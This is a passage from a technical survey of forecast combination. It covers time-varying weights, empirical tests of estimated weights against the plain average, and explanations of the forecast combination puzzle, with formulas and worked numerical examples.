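All the regressions so far assume fixed weights. *Structural change and the combination of forecasts* (Diebold and Pauly, 1987) lets the weights change over time in several ways. The regression can give recent squared errors more influence, as Bates and Granger's discounting does. Each weight can also be a polynomial function of time, such as $w_t = b_0 + b_1t$, where the $b$s are estimated, or the weights can vary randomly. Wang and colleagues report that changing weights helped substantially in Diebold and Pauly's numerical examples, but those examples had structural changes built in.

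Later work let the weights change in other ways. Deutsch and colleagues (1994) let them switch between regimes, either suddenly or gradually. Terui and van Dijk (2002) let them follow a random walk, so that each period's weight equals the previous one plus a random step. The weights are then hidden quantities in a state-space model, and the Kalman filter updates their estimates after each outcome.

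With two experts and weights that sum to one, the update to expert 1's weight is

$$\hat w_{\text{new}} = \hat w + \frac{P g}{P g^2 + \sigma^2}\,e_c.$$

Here $g$ is the gap $f_1 - f_2$, $e_c$ is the combined forecast's error, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the ordinary forecast noise, and $P$ is the variance that describes the current uncertainty about the weight. Before each update, $P$ grows by the variance of the random step.

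Suppose $\hat w$ is 0.5, $P$ is 0.04 and $\sigma^2$ is 4. The experts forecast 103 and 100, so the combined forecast is 101.5. If the outcome is 104, the error is 2.5 and expert 1's weight rises to 0.569. If the forecasts had been only 0.5 apart, the same error would have raised the weight only to 0.512, because it would have been weak evidence about which expert to trust. The combiner still has to choose or estimate the size of the random steps. If it is too large, the weights respond too much to noise, and if it is zero, the filter reduces to estimating a fixed weight.

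In *Time-varying Forecast Combination for High-Dimensional Data*, Chen and Maung (2020) assume only that the weights change smoothly over time, with no set formula. For each date, they run a regression in which observations nearby in time count most, and let the weights follow a straight line within that neighbourhood. Choosing the width of the neighbourhood involves the same compromise as choosing the length of a window. With the best width, a record ten times as long cuts the excess error from estimation to about a sixth, compared with a tenth when the true weights are constant and are estimated as fixed.

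The weights for the latest date are the hardest to estimate, because there are no later observations. Chen and Maung fill the gap with a mirror image of the recent data, which can reduce the variance of the estimated weights by more than 70 percent. In their simulations, the method beat existing ones under structural changes. The published version, *Time-varying forecast combination for high-dimensional data* (2023), also reports good results for inflation and unemployment. The method assumes that the weights change smoothly, though, so it will blur an abrupt break.

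Even when the best weights drift, the gain from tracking them can be small. Suppose the best weight on an expert rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9 over eighty quarters, while $V^*$ stays at 3.86 and $D$ at 7. A regression on all eighty quarters gives a weight of about 0.7, and the error variance is about 8.5 percent above the minimum, mostly because the weight is out of date. A regression on only the last twenty quarters gives a weight of about 0.85, but the estimate is noisier, and the error variance is still about 6 percent above the minimum. If the best weight had never moved, the excess would have been 1.3 percent with eighty quarters and 5.6 percent with twenty.

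Clemen and Winkler found that adapting the weights faster helped little in their data on US national product. Making each quarter count 1.1 times as much as the one before reduced the mean absolute error of their covariance-based combination by 2.2 percent, but a factor of 1.8 raised it by 23.4 percent. They suggested that the relationships between the four models' errors may have been fairly stable.

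## How estimated weights compare with the plain average

Tests on real data provide strong evidence that a combination usually forecasts better than the individual experts behind it. The evidence is mixed on whether weights estimated from past errors beat the plain average, and the differences are mostly small.

### Combinations against single experts

J. Scott Armstrong (2001), in a handbook chapter also called *Combining Forecasts*, collected 30 comparisons of the plain average's error with the average error of the individual forecasts. The subjects included company earnings, hog prices, housing starts and the survival of intensive-care patients. The plain average had the smaller error in all 30 comparisons, by 3 to 24 percent and by 12.5 percent on average.

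For squared and absolute errors, the plain average is never less accurate than the typical expert, so only the size of its gain is informative. The 12.5 percent figure, however, mixes several error measures. Zarnowitz's 1984 study of 79 forecasters of the US economy is listed with a 10 percent cut in root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the MSE. Batchelor and Dua's 1995 study, which averaged ten economists' forecasts at a time, is listed with a 16.4 percent cut in the MSE. That equals a cut of only 8.6 percent in RMSE, so averaging reduced the error more in Zarnowitz's study.

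The gain from averaging also depends on how different the forecasting methods are. Lobo and Nair (1990) forecast the quarterly earnings of 96 firms. By Armstrong's calculation, averaging two forecasts from professional analysts reduced the mean absolute percentage error by 0.6 percent, and averaging two statistical extrapolations reduced it by 2.1 percent. Averaging one of each reduced it by 5.2 percent.

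Combining forecasts is less likely to improve on the best individual forecast than on a typical one. *To combine or not to combine* (2005) used the 3,003 series of the M3 competition, a later round of Makridakis's forecasting contests, and found that the best individual forecasts did as well as the best combinations. But nobody could have known beforehand which forecasts would turn out best. When forecasters had to choose using earlier data, a combination was a safer choice than an individual method.

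Other studies have found the same when someone has to pick the expert in advance. Meade and Islam (1998), whom Armstrong cites, applied seven forecasting methods to 47 data sets on the spread of new technologies, and the combination beat the best-fitting method in 77 percent of the forecasts. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, used the M5 competition of 2020, in which teams forecast daily sales at Walmart. For each sales series, they picked the team that had recently been most accurate. That team's errors in the following week were 5 to 13 percent larger than those of the plain average, depending on how many teams were in the pool.

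Medians also do well against single models. *Learning from the past*, a paper on short-term COVID-19 forecasting, gives results for the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, where teams submitted weekly forecasts for up to 32 countries. The hub's combined forecast, the equally weighted median of the submissions, scored better than 84 percent of the participating models' forecasts of cases and 92 percent of their forecasts of deaths. The forecasts covered a range of possible outcomes, not only single numbers.

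Makridakis and Winkler (1983), in *Averages of Forecasts*, found that including more methods in a simple average improves its accuracy and makes that accuracy depend less on which methods are chosen.

### Estimated weights up to 2018

None of this shows that the weights should be equal. That would require comparing the plain average with other combinations of the same forecasts.

Clemen wrote in the 1989 review that in many studies the plain average had performed best or almost best. One of these was the M-competition, whose organisers found a simple average more accurate than a weighted combination. Clemen asked why the simple average works so well, and under what conditions other methods work better. Clemen catalogued the studies but did not count wins and losses or measure the average difference between rules. Armstrong added that the reviewed studies gave little reason in advance to prefer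 any of the methods, which favours equal weights.

The plain average did well again in a large test on economic growth. In *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, Stock and Watson (2004) combined forecasts from small statistical models, each using one predictor. The data were quarterly, from 1959 to 1999, with up to 73 predictors per country. The models were unstable over time and across countries. On average, they forecast worse than an autoregression, which uses only past growth, but combinations of them often beat it. The most successful combinations, like the plain average, reacted least to the models' recent accuracy.

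Stock and Watson called the repeated finding that the plain average matches or beats weights that should in theory be better the "forecast combination puzzle". They noted that this finding is hard to explain if the relationships between the forecasts and the outcome are stable.

Results are similar for surveys of professional economists. *Combining expert forecasts* (Genre, Kenny and colleagues, 2013) compared many combination rules on the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, including trimmed means, weights based on past performance and least-squares weights. Only a few rules beat the plain average for euro area growth and unemployment, but the evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation.

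In the 2010 working paper *Combining the forecasts in the ECB survey of professional forecasters*, Kenny, Genre and colleagues judged the gains for inflation significant even after allowing for the number of rules they had tried. But in the version published in 2013, they warned against assuming that any of the improvements would persist. The survey began only in 1999, so both versions rest on little more than a decade of outcomes.

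Estimated weights did better in the M4 competition of 2018, which had 100,000 series. Pablo Montero-Manso and colleagues came second with a weighted combination of nine forecasting methods. They trained a machine-learning model to set the weights from features of each series, such as the strength of its trend. According to the organisers' results, their average percentage error was 11.72, against 12.56 for a benchmark that took the plain average of three exponential smoothing methods. Fotios Petropoulos and Ivan Svetunkov came sixth with a simple combination, the median of four methods' forecasts, and their error was nearly as low, at 11.89. The three entries combined different methods, so the weights alone do not account for the differences in error.

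The median is an alternative to the plain average that ignores how extreme the outlying forecasts are. Armstrong cites studies of US economic forecasts in which the choice between the two mattered little. Agnew (1985) found that the median of 16 economists' forecasts had a mean absolute error about 4.8 percent lower than that of their average. McNees (1992) found almost no difference between the median and the average of 22 economists' forecasts. The average did slightly better on squared errors and the median on absolute errors.

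### Panels whose members come and go

Most weighting rules assume that every expert has forecast every past outcome. Surveys are rarely this complete, because experts join, leave, skip a few quarters and return. If two experts have never answered the same survey, the combiner cannot estimate the covariance of their errors.

Rules that ignore covariances can also produce poor weights. Suppose two equally good experts both miss by 1 in calm quarters and by 5 in recession quarters. Expert A answered eight surveys, all in calm quarters, and has an MSE of 1. Expert B answered the same eight surveys plus two in recession quarters, and has an MSE of 5.8. Inverse-MSE weights would give A 85 percent of the weight, only because A did not answer the recession surveys.

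In *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts* (2008 working paper, published in a journal in 2009), Capistrán and Timmermann measured how irregularly members of the US Survey of Professional Forecasters respond. Frequent members, defined as those who took part at least 75 percent of the time, have an 84 percent chance of answering a quarter's survey if they answered the previous one. At that rate, the chance of answering all of the next four surveys is about one half, and the chance of reaching 20 answers in a row is under 4 percent. Infrequent members who miss a survey have a 97 percent chance of missing the next one.

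They first simulated complete panels of 4 to 20 experts with 50 to 200 periods of data. These results are MSEs relative to the plain average, so values below 1 are improvements:

| Simulated experts | Number of experts | Periods | Sum-to-one regression | Free regression with constant | Bias-adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alike | 4 | 200 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| All alike | 20 | 50 | 1.67 | 1.79 | 1.04 |
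| Differing in ability | 4 | 200 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Differing in ability | 20 | 50 | 1.17 | 1.21 | 0.74 |
| Differing in ability | 20 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Regression weights are clearly more accurate than the plain average if the experts differ and there are many more periods than experts. With 20 experts and 50 periods, the plain average is more accurate even though the experts differ.

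The bias-adjusted average in the last column is Capistrán and Timmermann's own proposal. It takes the plain average $\bar f$ and corrects it with a regression on past outcomes:

$$f_c = \alpha + \beta \bar f.$$

The combiner estimates only two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, however many experts there are. In the earlier example of two overreacting sales forecasters, the perfect combination had this form, with $\alpha = 50$ and $\beta = 0.5$. The method keeps the experts' weights equal and corrects only the errors they share, such as a common bias or a tendency to exaggerate.

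Inverse-MSE weighting gave an MSE between 93 and 100 percent of the plain average's in every complete-panel experiment. Some of this advantage must be an artefact, because it also appears when all the experts are alike and their errors are independent over time. In that case, weights that sum to one and depend only on earlier errors cannot beat equal weights on average.

Capistrán and Timmermann then removed forecasts from the simulated panels to imitate the gaps in the real survey. The regressions could use only experts with at least 20 forecasts in a row. In about a third of the periods, there were too few such experts, so the method used the plain average instead. In the other periods, it left out everyone with a shorter record. The regressions therefore performed worse relative to the plain average than before, because the plain average uses every available forecast. The bias-adjusted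 average does too, and it remained the best method overall.

The test on real survey data covered forecasts of 14 US economic variables one to four quarters ahead, with 77 test quarters for the shortest horizon. All the regression combinations did worse than the plain average, some by a wide margin. Filling the gaps with estimated forecasts had helped a little in the simulations but did not beat the plain average here. The only two methods that did better on average were inverse-MSE weighting and a method that used a statistical criterion to decide each time whether the bias adjustment was worth making. The second method improved the forecasts for nearly half of the variables, including consumer prices and unemployment.

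Capistrán and Timmermann found very little evidence that bad forecasters leave and good ones stay, so a long record may not be a sign of quality. Past accuracy predicted exits for only a few variables, and for those, the more accurate forecasters were often more likely to leave.

### Comparisons since 2024

Su and colleagues provide the most detailed recent test because they applied the same rules to both a fixed and a changing pool of experts. They measured accuracy as the forecasts' RMSE divided by that of a naive forecast that repeats the last value.

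The fixed pool consists of the top teams in the M5 competition. Su and colleagues used 154 series of Walmart sales, from total sales down to departments within stores. They estimated the weights from the first 21 days of the teams' forecasts and tested them on the next seven:

| Teams combined | Plain average | Inverse-MSE | Common correlation | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.348 | 0.347 | 0.351 | 0.430 |
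| 10 | 0.353 | 0.352 | 0.353 | 0.560 |
| 15 | 0.351 | 0.348 | 0.343 | 0.935 |
| 20 | 0.354 | 0.351 | 0.345 | 2.314 |
| 50 | 0.368 | 0.361 | 0.352 | 0.788 |

The common-correlation rule uses the variance-minimising formula with a separate error variance for each expert but one shared correlation for every pair. Su and colleagues also tried estimating every correlation separately, which did significantly worse than assuming a common one. Ridge regression, a free regression with a penalty on large weights, did worst by far when it had to estimate 20 weights from 21 days.

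Inverse-MSE weights beat the plain average for every pool size, but by less than 2 percent. The common-correlation rule beat it by up to 4.2 percent, with the largest gain in the 50-team pool, which included weaker forecasters. The plain average of only the top five teams beat every weighted average of all 50 in the table. However, the leaderboard that identified the top five covered the test week, so this choice used hindsight.

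The second data set is the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 2000 to mid-2025. Here the panel changed from quarter to quarter, and the weights came from the previous eight quarters:

| Variable and quarter forecast | Plain average | Inverse-MSE | Common correlation | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, current quarter | 0.600 | 0.612 | 0.623 | 1.515 |
| GDP growth, next quarter | 1.597 | 1.591 | 1.584 | 2.257 |
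| Change in unemployment, current quarter | 0.814 | 0.786 | 0.963 | 3.372 |
| Change in unemployment, next quarter | 2.713 | 2.594 | 2.578 | 2.521 |
| Inflation, current quarter | 0.761 | 0.815 | 0.797 | 1.200 |
| Inflation, next quarter | 1.197 | 1.217 | 1.205 | 1.598 |

Inverse-MSE weights won three of the six comparisons with the plain average, the common-correlation rule won two, and ridge regression won one. The largest gains were for next-quarter unemployment, but that row is the least reliable. US unemployment rose by about nine percentage points in the second quarter of 2020. An error of nine points adds about as much to the sum of squared errors as a hundred errors of 0.9 points, so that single quarter may have decided the ranking. In Liu and Vasnev's test on the same survey, which stopped in 2019, the plain average had a slightly lower MSE for unemployment than the sum-to-one regression.

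Su and colleagues' own method beat the plain average in both data sets, by 2 to 6 percent. It uses past errors but also gives less weight to forecasts far from the current average, so its success is not evidence for weights based on past errors alone.

For a wide range of series, estimated weights perform almost the same as the plain average. *The Simulacrum* (2026) tested a neural network trained to combine forecasts from two families of statistical models, exponential smoothing and ARIMA. On the Monash archive, a large collection of real time series, the trained combination beat an equal-weight average of the two forecasts in about 49 to 59 percent of cases, depending on the data set.

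Results are more mixed in epidemic forecasting. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* covers US hospital admissions for influenza over three seasons, 2022–23 to 2024–25. The untrained combination was an equally weighted median of the models' forecasts, and the trained ones weighted the models by recent performance. At least one trained combination beat the untrained median in each season, but which one varied with the season, the accuracy measure and whether the forecasts were national or for single states.

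A health agency would have had to choose one of them beforehand. A median with weights based on the previous six weeks would have looked like a good choice, because it beat the untrained median in the first two seasons, though sometimes only marginally. In 2024–25, a season with several peaks and rapid changes in admissions, it did worse than the untrained median nationally and at state level.

### Where estimated weights clearly won

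Armstrong describes three studies in which weights based on past accuracy beat equal weights. Lobo (1991) combined two analysts' forecasts and two extrapolations of company earnings. The average error was 56 percent with equal weights and 52.8 percent with the weighted combinations, and all four weighting schemes beat equal weights. Shamseldin, O'Connor and Liang (1997) forecast river flow from rainfall in 11 regions. Equal weights reduced the percentage error by 9.4 percent, and two weighting schemes reduced it by an average of 14.6 percent. In both studies, the weighted combinations had about 6 percent less error than the plain average. Krishnamurti and colleagues (1999) found that regression weights also beat equal weights for forecasts of wind and precipitation one to three days ahead.

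In several of these cases, some forecasts were better than others for lasting reasons. Analysts know things about a company that its past earnings do not show, and Armstrong's earlier review of 14 studies found analysts' forecasts of annual earnings more accurate than extrapolations. Weather models also differ in ways that last beyond a few forecasts.

Methods that beat the plain average also had plenty of data relative to the number of weights they estimated. Weather forecasters learn the outcome within days, so they build up a long record quickly. Lobo had data on 96 firms, and Montero-Manso and colleagues could learn from 100,000 series. The M5 teams had only 21 days of data, and the gains there came from rules that estimated one variance per team and at most one correlation.

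Economic forecasters usually offer neither advantage. MacLaughlin (1973), another of Armstrong's sources, ranked 12 US econometric services by accuracy and found that the rankings for 1971 and 1972 were negatively related. Pencavel (1971) compared five econometric models for the UK from 1962 to 1967 and found that the most accurate model in one year was no more likely than the others to be the most accurate in the next. If last year's ranking doesn't help predict next year's, weights based on it only add noise.

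Estimated weights sometimes beat the plain average in macroeconomics. Clemen lists a 1985 study by Agnew in which a Bayesian weighting of the Blue Chip panel, a group of US economic forecasters, beat both the panel's average and its median. But that study covered only six years of annual forecasts.

### How much these tests can settle

Six years is unusually short, but even long economic records are too short to detect small gains. Suppose a combiner knows the exact variance-minimising weights, and they give an MSE 5 percent lower than the plain average does. If the errors are normal and independent from quarter to quarter, the measured gain would typically be two standard errors from zero only after about 310 quarters, or nearly 80 years. For the experts with error variances of 4 and 9 and a correlation of 0.5, the best weights cut the MSE by 19 percent, and about 77 quarters would be enough,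 which is the number Capistrán and Timmermann had for their shortest horizon.

Adding more series to a comparison strengthens the evidence less than it seems to. The 154 Walmart series all cover the same test week, and many are sums of others, so an unusual few days would affect most of them. Studies of US survey forecasts also share much of their data, so when several of them favour the plain average, their results partly reflect the same recessions.

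The choice of test period can change which method performs best, as a single quarter did with the hog prices. The six-week weights would have looked best in an influenza study that ended in spring 2024.

Trying many rules creates a bias in favour of estimated weights. Suppose six weighting rules are no better than the plain average, and each has an even chance of beating it in a given test. If their results were independent, at least one would win 98 percent of the time. Real rules give similar forecasts, so the true figure is lower, but the best of many rules will still look better than it is. Genre and colleagues used White's reality check to correct for this bias. The test resamples the data to estimate how large the best rule's advantage would be if no rule were better than the plain average, and compares the actual advantage with that estimate. Most of the older studies made no such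 correction.

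## Why the plain average is hard to beat

If the combiner knows the variance-minimising weights, no other weights that sum to one can give a lower error variance. The plain average can do better only because the combiner has to estimate those weights, and the estimates contain errors. But equal weights are rarely the best ones, so using them also raises the error variance. The plain average does better when this increase is smaller than the increase from estimation error.

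### Two costs

For two unbiased experts, the parabola derived earlier gives the MSE at any weight $w$ on expert 1:

$$\text{MSE}(w) = V^* + (w - w^*)^2 D.$$

Here $w^*$ is the variance-minimising weight, $V^*$ the smallest achievable error variance and $D$ the variance of $e_1 - e_2$. The best combination's error is uncorrelated with $e_1 - e_2$, so using a weight $w$ instead of $w^*$ adds the variance of $(w - w^*)(e_1 - e_2)$ to $V^*$.

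The plain average sets $w$ to 1/2. The formula for the best weight gives $w^* - 1/2 = (\sigma_2^2 - \sigma_1^2)/(2D)$, so equal weights cost

$$\frac{(\sigma_2^2 - \sigma_1^2)^2}{4D}.$$

An estimated weight $\hat w$ misses $w^*$ by a different amount in every sample. If the misses average zero and are unrelated to the next period's errors, the expected cost is the variance of $\hat w$ times $D$. With $T$ past errors, the sum-to-one regression gives a weight with a variance of about $V^*/(TD)$, so the cost is about $V^*/T$. With $p$ experts there are $p-1$ free weights, and the cost is about

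$$\frac{p-1}{T}\,V^*.$$

Five experts and 40 past errors, for example, mean an MSE about 10 percent above the minimum.

### How long a record the combiner needs

For two experts, estimation starts to pay when $V^*/T$ falls below the cost of equal weights. Substituting $V^* = \sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2(1-\rho^2)/D$ and solving for $T$ gives the break-even length, in which $D$ cancels:

$$T = \frac{4\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2(1-\rho^2)}{(\sigma_2^2-\sigma_1^2)^2}.$$

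Suppose the error variances are 4 and 5 and the correlation is 0.5. By the formula, estimated weights need 4 × 20 × 0.75 / 1 = 60 past errors, or 15 years of quarterly forecasts, just to match the plain average. The best weights, 0.61 and 0.39, would lower the MSE from 3.37 to 3.31, and it takes about 120 errors to get half of that gain.

With variances of 4 and 9 the formula gives 4 × 36 × 0.75 / 25 = 4.3 past errors, which is too short a record for the approximation $V^*/T$ to be reliable. If the errors are normal, estimating the weights adds exactly $V^*/(T-2)$ to the error variance. With five past errors that is 1.29, more than the 0.89 that equal weights add, and estimated weights become the better choice at seven. For variances of 4 and 5 the exact answer is 62, so the approximation does little harm there.

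| Error variances | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4.4 | 440 | 330 | 158 |
| 4 and 5 | 80 | 60 | 29 |
| 4 and 6 | 24 | 18 | 9 |
| 4 and 9 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The difference in the forecasts' accuracy matters far more than the correlation between their errors. A 10 percent gap in error variance is practically impossible to exploit with economic data, while a 50 percent gap takes a few years of data to exploit.

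With two experts, the break-even length is also one divided by the fraction by which averaging raises the MSE above its minimum. In the case of 4 and 5, this fraction is 1/60, so the break-even length is 60 past errors. With $p$ experts, the break-even length is $p-1$ divided by the same fraction, so an increase of 5 percent gives a break-even length of about 20 past errors with two experts and 120 with seven.

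All of this assumes unbiased experts, a stable covariance matrix and errors that are independent from one period to the next. If errors persist, the same number of them carries less information. Suppose the best combination's error and the gap between the forecasts each have a correlation of 0.5 with their own previous value, and this correlation halves with each further period back. The estimated weight then has about 1.67 times the variance, and someone who estimates the weights once and uses them for years would need about 100 past errors instead of 60.

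### Noise in the estimated weights

The best-known explanation is that estimating the weights adds more error than the best weights could remove. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, supported it with a simulation and a reanalysis of some of Stock and Watson's results. They found that the estimation noise is not large but is enough to explain the puzzle. They also thought the average's advantage in the Stock and Watson example was too small to matter in practice. In a later article, Wallis wrote that the average does better when its squared bias is less than the estimation variance, which in the notation above is $(1/2 - w^*)^2 < \operatorname{Var}(\hat w)$.

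Their central result covers the case in which equal weights are exactly right. According to the restatement in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023), the average's MSE is then lower than the other combination's by approximately the mean squared difference between the two combined forecasts. If they typically differ by 0.3, the average's MSE is lower by about 0.09.

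In the simulation, each outcome depends on the previous two outcomes plus a random shock. One forecaster uses only the latest outcome, and the other uses only the one before it, as if the data arrived a period late. Claeskens and colleagues reran this design a million times for each setting, estimating the weights from 28 past errors. The table gives the combined forecast's error variance for four of their settings, along with the break-even length from the formula above.

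| Effect of last outcome, of the one before | Break-even length | Plain average | Full covariance formula | Inverse-MSE weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4 | none | 1.032 | 1.067 | 1.034 |
| 0.5, −0.6 | 116 | 1.312 | 1.349 | 1.310 |
| 0.5, −0.7 | 27 | 1.464 | 1.464 | 1.441 |
| 0.5, −0.9 | 4 | 2.706 | 2.284 | 2.320 |

The first-order theory predicts these results well. In the first row, the forecasters are equally accurate, and estimating the weights raises the error by 3.5 percent, compared with a predicted 1/28, or 3.6 percent. In the third row, the actual record is almost the same length as the break-even record, and the two methods tie.

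Inverse-MSE weights lose almost nothing in the first row, beat both alternatives in the middle two, and come close to the full formula in the last. This fits Smith and Wallis's advice to ignore covariances when estimating weights. They also supported that advice with a large-sample approximation to the variance of the weight.

For two equally accurate experts with normal errors and a correlation of $\rho$, estimating the covariance makes the standard deviation of the weight $1/(1-\rho)$ times as large as it is with inverse-MSE weights, which ignore the correlation. That is twice as large at a correlation of 0.5 and ten times as large at 0.9. Noise in the inverse-MSE weights therefore adds $(1-\rho)^2$ times as much to the expected squared error of the combined forecast as noise in the full formula's weights, or a hundredth as much at a correlation of 0.9. When the experts differ in accuracy,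 ignoring the correlation also pulls the weights towards equality, and the error this adds does not shrink as the record grows.

### Weights that move with the forecasts

Claeskens and colleagues object to the way forecasters usually derive the weights. The derivation treats them as fixed numbers, but in practice the weights are random, because they depend on the sample. If the weight is also related to the gap between the forecasts, a combination of two unbiased forecasts is biased by

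$$\text{cov}(\hat w,\, f_1 - f_2).$$

Suppose the weight on expert 1 is 0.6 half of the time, when expert 1's forecast is on average 2 above expert 2's, and 0.4 the other half, when it is on average 2 below. Both experts are unbiased and the average weight is one half, but the combined forecast is 0.2 too high on average because the larger weight goes to whichever forecast tends to be higher.

Randomness in the weights also removes the guarantee that the combination is at least as good as every individual forecaster. When the two effects in the simulation are 0.5 and −0.2, the better forecaster alone has an error variance of 1.042, compared with 1.084 for the combination with estimated "optimal" weights and 1.097 for the plain average.

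This explanation of the puzzle mostly restates the argument about noise in a more general form. The squared bias was negligible in every setting that Claeskens and colleagues simulated, and they point out that adding a constant to the combination would absorb the bias. In the first row of the table above, the variance of the weight accounts for nearly all the extra error. The bias could matter more when the record is very short or the errors are persistent, because the weights and the next forecasts are then more likely to move together.

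### Small gains from better weights

With three experts and 100 past errors, estimation noise in the weights makes the combined forecast only about 2 percent worse. This noise can explain why the plain average is hard to beat only if the best weights would improve on the average by less than that, so Elliott asked how large the improvement can be.

Elliott assumed that the experts are equally accurate, that no two experts' errors are negatively correlated and that none of the best weights is negative. Then the MSE of the plain average is at most 11 percent above the minimum with three experts and 25 percent with four. With three, the worst case is when two experts' errors are uncorrelated and the third's have a correlation of 0.5 with each of theirs. The best combination then averages the first two experts and drops the third. In this case, estimated weights would start to give a lower MSE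 than the plain average after about 18 past errors.

Real forecasters are rarely that independent. If the pair's errors have a correlation of 0.4 and the third expert's best weight is still zero, averaging all three raises the error variance by less than 5 percent, and the break-even length rises to about 42.

The possible loss from averaging grows with the number of experts. With ten experts, averaging can more than double the MSE, but only in an unusual pool where four are independent and the other six all make the same errors.

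This argument depends heavily on its restrictions. Assuming equal accuracy removes the main reason for weighting experts differently. If two experts' errors have variances of 4 and 9 and a correlation of 0.5, the error variance of the plain average is 23 percent higher than that of the optimal weighted average. Elliott defends the assumption with the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, where most pairs of forecasters of real GDP have similar error variances. The ban on negative weights has weaker support, because Elliott justifies it partly by the good empirical performance of averaging, which the argument is supposed to explain.

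### Outcomes that nobody can predict

An unforeseeable shock adds the same amount to every expert's error, and earlier sections showed that it leaves the best weights unchanged. Elliott (2011), in *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict*, pointed out that it still reduces the relative gain from using them. If $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the shock, and $A$ and $B$ are the variances that the plain average and the best combination would have without it, averaging raises the MSE by a factor of

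$$\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2 + A}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2 + B}.$$

This approaches 1 as the shock grows. The absolute gain, $A - B$, stays the same, but the shock makes past errors noisier and the weights harder to estimate.

In the earlier example, the experts' own errors have variances of 1 and 6. If the shared shock's variance were 30 instead of 3, the experts' error variances would be 31 and 36. The best weights would still be 6/7 and 1/7, and the average's MSE would still be 0.89 above the minimum. But that gap would be only 2.9 percent of the minimum MSE, and the break-even length would rise from about 4 to about 35.

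Elliott simulated three experts with own-error variances of 1, 5 and 5, for whom the best weights are 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. The combiner started with 40 past errors and updated the weights over the next 40 periods:

| Standard deviation of shared shock | Extra MSE from averaging, relative to estimated weights | Share of tests rejecting equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.2% | 100% |
| 2 | 7.6% | 85% |
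| 3 | 1.9% | 56% |
| 4 | −0.4% | 36% |
| 7 | −2.5% | 18% |

The estimated weights averaged about 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125 in every row. In the fourth row, plain averaging was slightly more accurate than using the estimated weights, although more than a third of the tests correctly rejected equal weights. A forecaster can therefore have good statistical evidence that the best weights are unequal and still forecast no better by estimating them.

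*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) cites Huang and Lee (2010) for an older argument, that the best weights are close to equal when forecasts have little predictive content. In Elliott's account, however, the best weights can be far from equal and still improve very little on the plain average.

Outcomes further ahead are usually harder to predict, so Elliott expected estimated weights to do worse relative to the plain average at longer horizons. The test of this prediction used three statistical methods and seven US economic series. For unemployment, averaging had a 14.1 percent higher MSE than estimated weights one quarter ahead, but only 2.6 percent higher a year ahead. For GDP, averaging did as well as estimated weights one quarter ahead and 12.7 percent better a year ahead. Imports did not follow the pattern, and inflation did not fit it neatly, since it was almost as hard to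 predict one quarter ahead as four. Hardly any of the differences were statistically significant.

### How often the gains are small

The bounds describe only the worst cases, so Elliott and Liao examined what gains are typical. They drew random correlation matrices for the experts' own errors under the same restrictions as before, and added a shared shock as large as each expert's own error. In the vast majority of draws, averaging was less than 5 percent worse than using the optimal weights. With seven experts and 100 past errors, the 6 percent noise from estimating the weights exceeded nearly all of the possible gains over averaging. With 200 past errors, the noise still exceeded about 90 percent of them.

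The result reverses when the best weights can be negative. With seven experts and 100 past errors, estimated weights had an MSE 4.8 percent higher than the average's when negative best weights were ruled out, and 4.8 percent lower when they were allowed. Whether small gains explain the puzzle therefore depends heavily on how often the best weights for real experts would be negative.

Elliott and Liao support their restrictions with survey forecasts of US real GDP from 1968 to 2019. They tried to remove the shared shock by measuring each forecast's distance from an estimate of the best possible forecast, and the remaining errors were still positively correlated for every pair. But their estimate came from a simple model that predicts growth from its last value. Any mistake in that model enters every forecaster's measured error, which makes the errors look more alike than they are. *From Many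 Models, One* (2025) notes that they also assume the forecasts are unbiased.

Even when no other weights that sum to one do much better than the plain average, the average may still use the forecasters' information poorly. Wallis describes work by Crowe (2010) showing that consensus forecasts of economic growth put too much weight on information that all the forecasters share. Crowe adjusted the average using its latest revision, with a model fitted to 38 countries from 1989 to 2006. This could have reduced the root mean squared error for 2007 and 2008 by about 5 percent.

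### Experts whose accuracy changes

If the experts' relative accuracy changes, the best weights change too, and past errors are evidence about the old ones. A longer record reduces noise but does not solve this problem, because the errors it adds are older and less relevant.

Suppose two experts have error variances of 4 and 9, their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the variances occasionally swap. A forecaster who knows the variances but not whether they have just swapped gives a weight of 6/7 to the expert believed to be more accurate and 1/7 to the other. If that belief is right, the combined forecast has an error variance of 3.86, which is 0.89 lower than that of the plain average. If it is wrong, the error variance is 7.43, which is 2.68 higher. The forecaster therefore has to be right three times out of four to match the plain average.

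The same ratio applies to any such swap. Equal weights are halfway between the two sets of best weights, so the wrong set is twice as far from the best weights as equal weights are, and it adds four times as much mean squared error.

Unstable variances can also make the estimated weights less accurate, even when the best weights never change. Suppose all the experts' errors are five times as large in a recession, and a record of 40 quarters includes four recession quarters. Those four quarters account for about three quarters of the sum of squared errors, so they largely determine the weights. The record is then about as informative as seven ordinary quarters. With two experts, estimation noise adds about 14 percent to the minimum MSE in the calm quarters that follow, compared with 2.5 percent if the variances had been constant.

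*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* cites Hendry and Clements (2004), who showed that methods for finding the best weights may do worse than the plain average when every model is misspecified and the variables behind the forecasts undergo sudden breaks.

Elliott noted in 2011 that few documented tests had rejected stable weights. That is a fair objection to using instability as a catch-all explanation, though tests on a few dozen noisy forecast errors would miss many real changes. The better evidence for instability is indirect. For example, rankings of economic forecasters did not persist from one year to the next.

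### Models fitted first, weights second

Forecasters normally fit each model on its own and then estimate the weights with the models' coefficients held fixed. Frazier and colleagues argue that this two-step procedure creates the puzzle, because it makes real differences between combinations hard to detect and leaves the combination less accurate than it could be.

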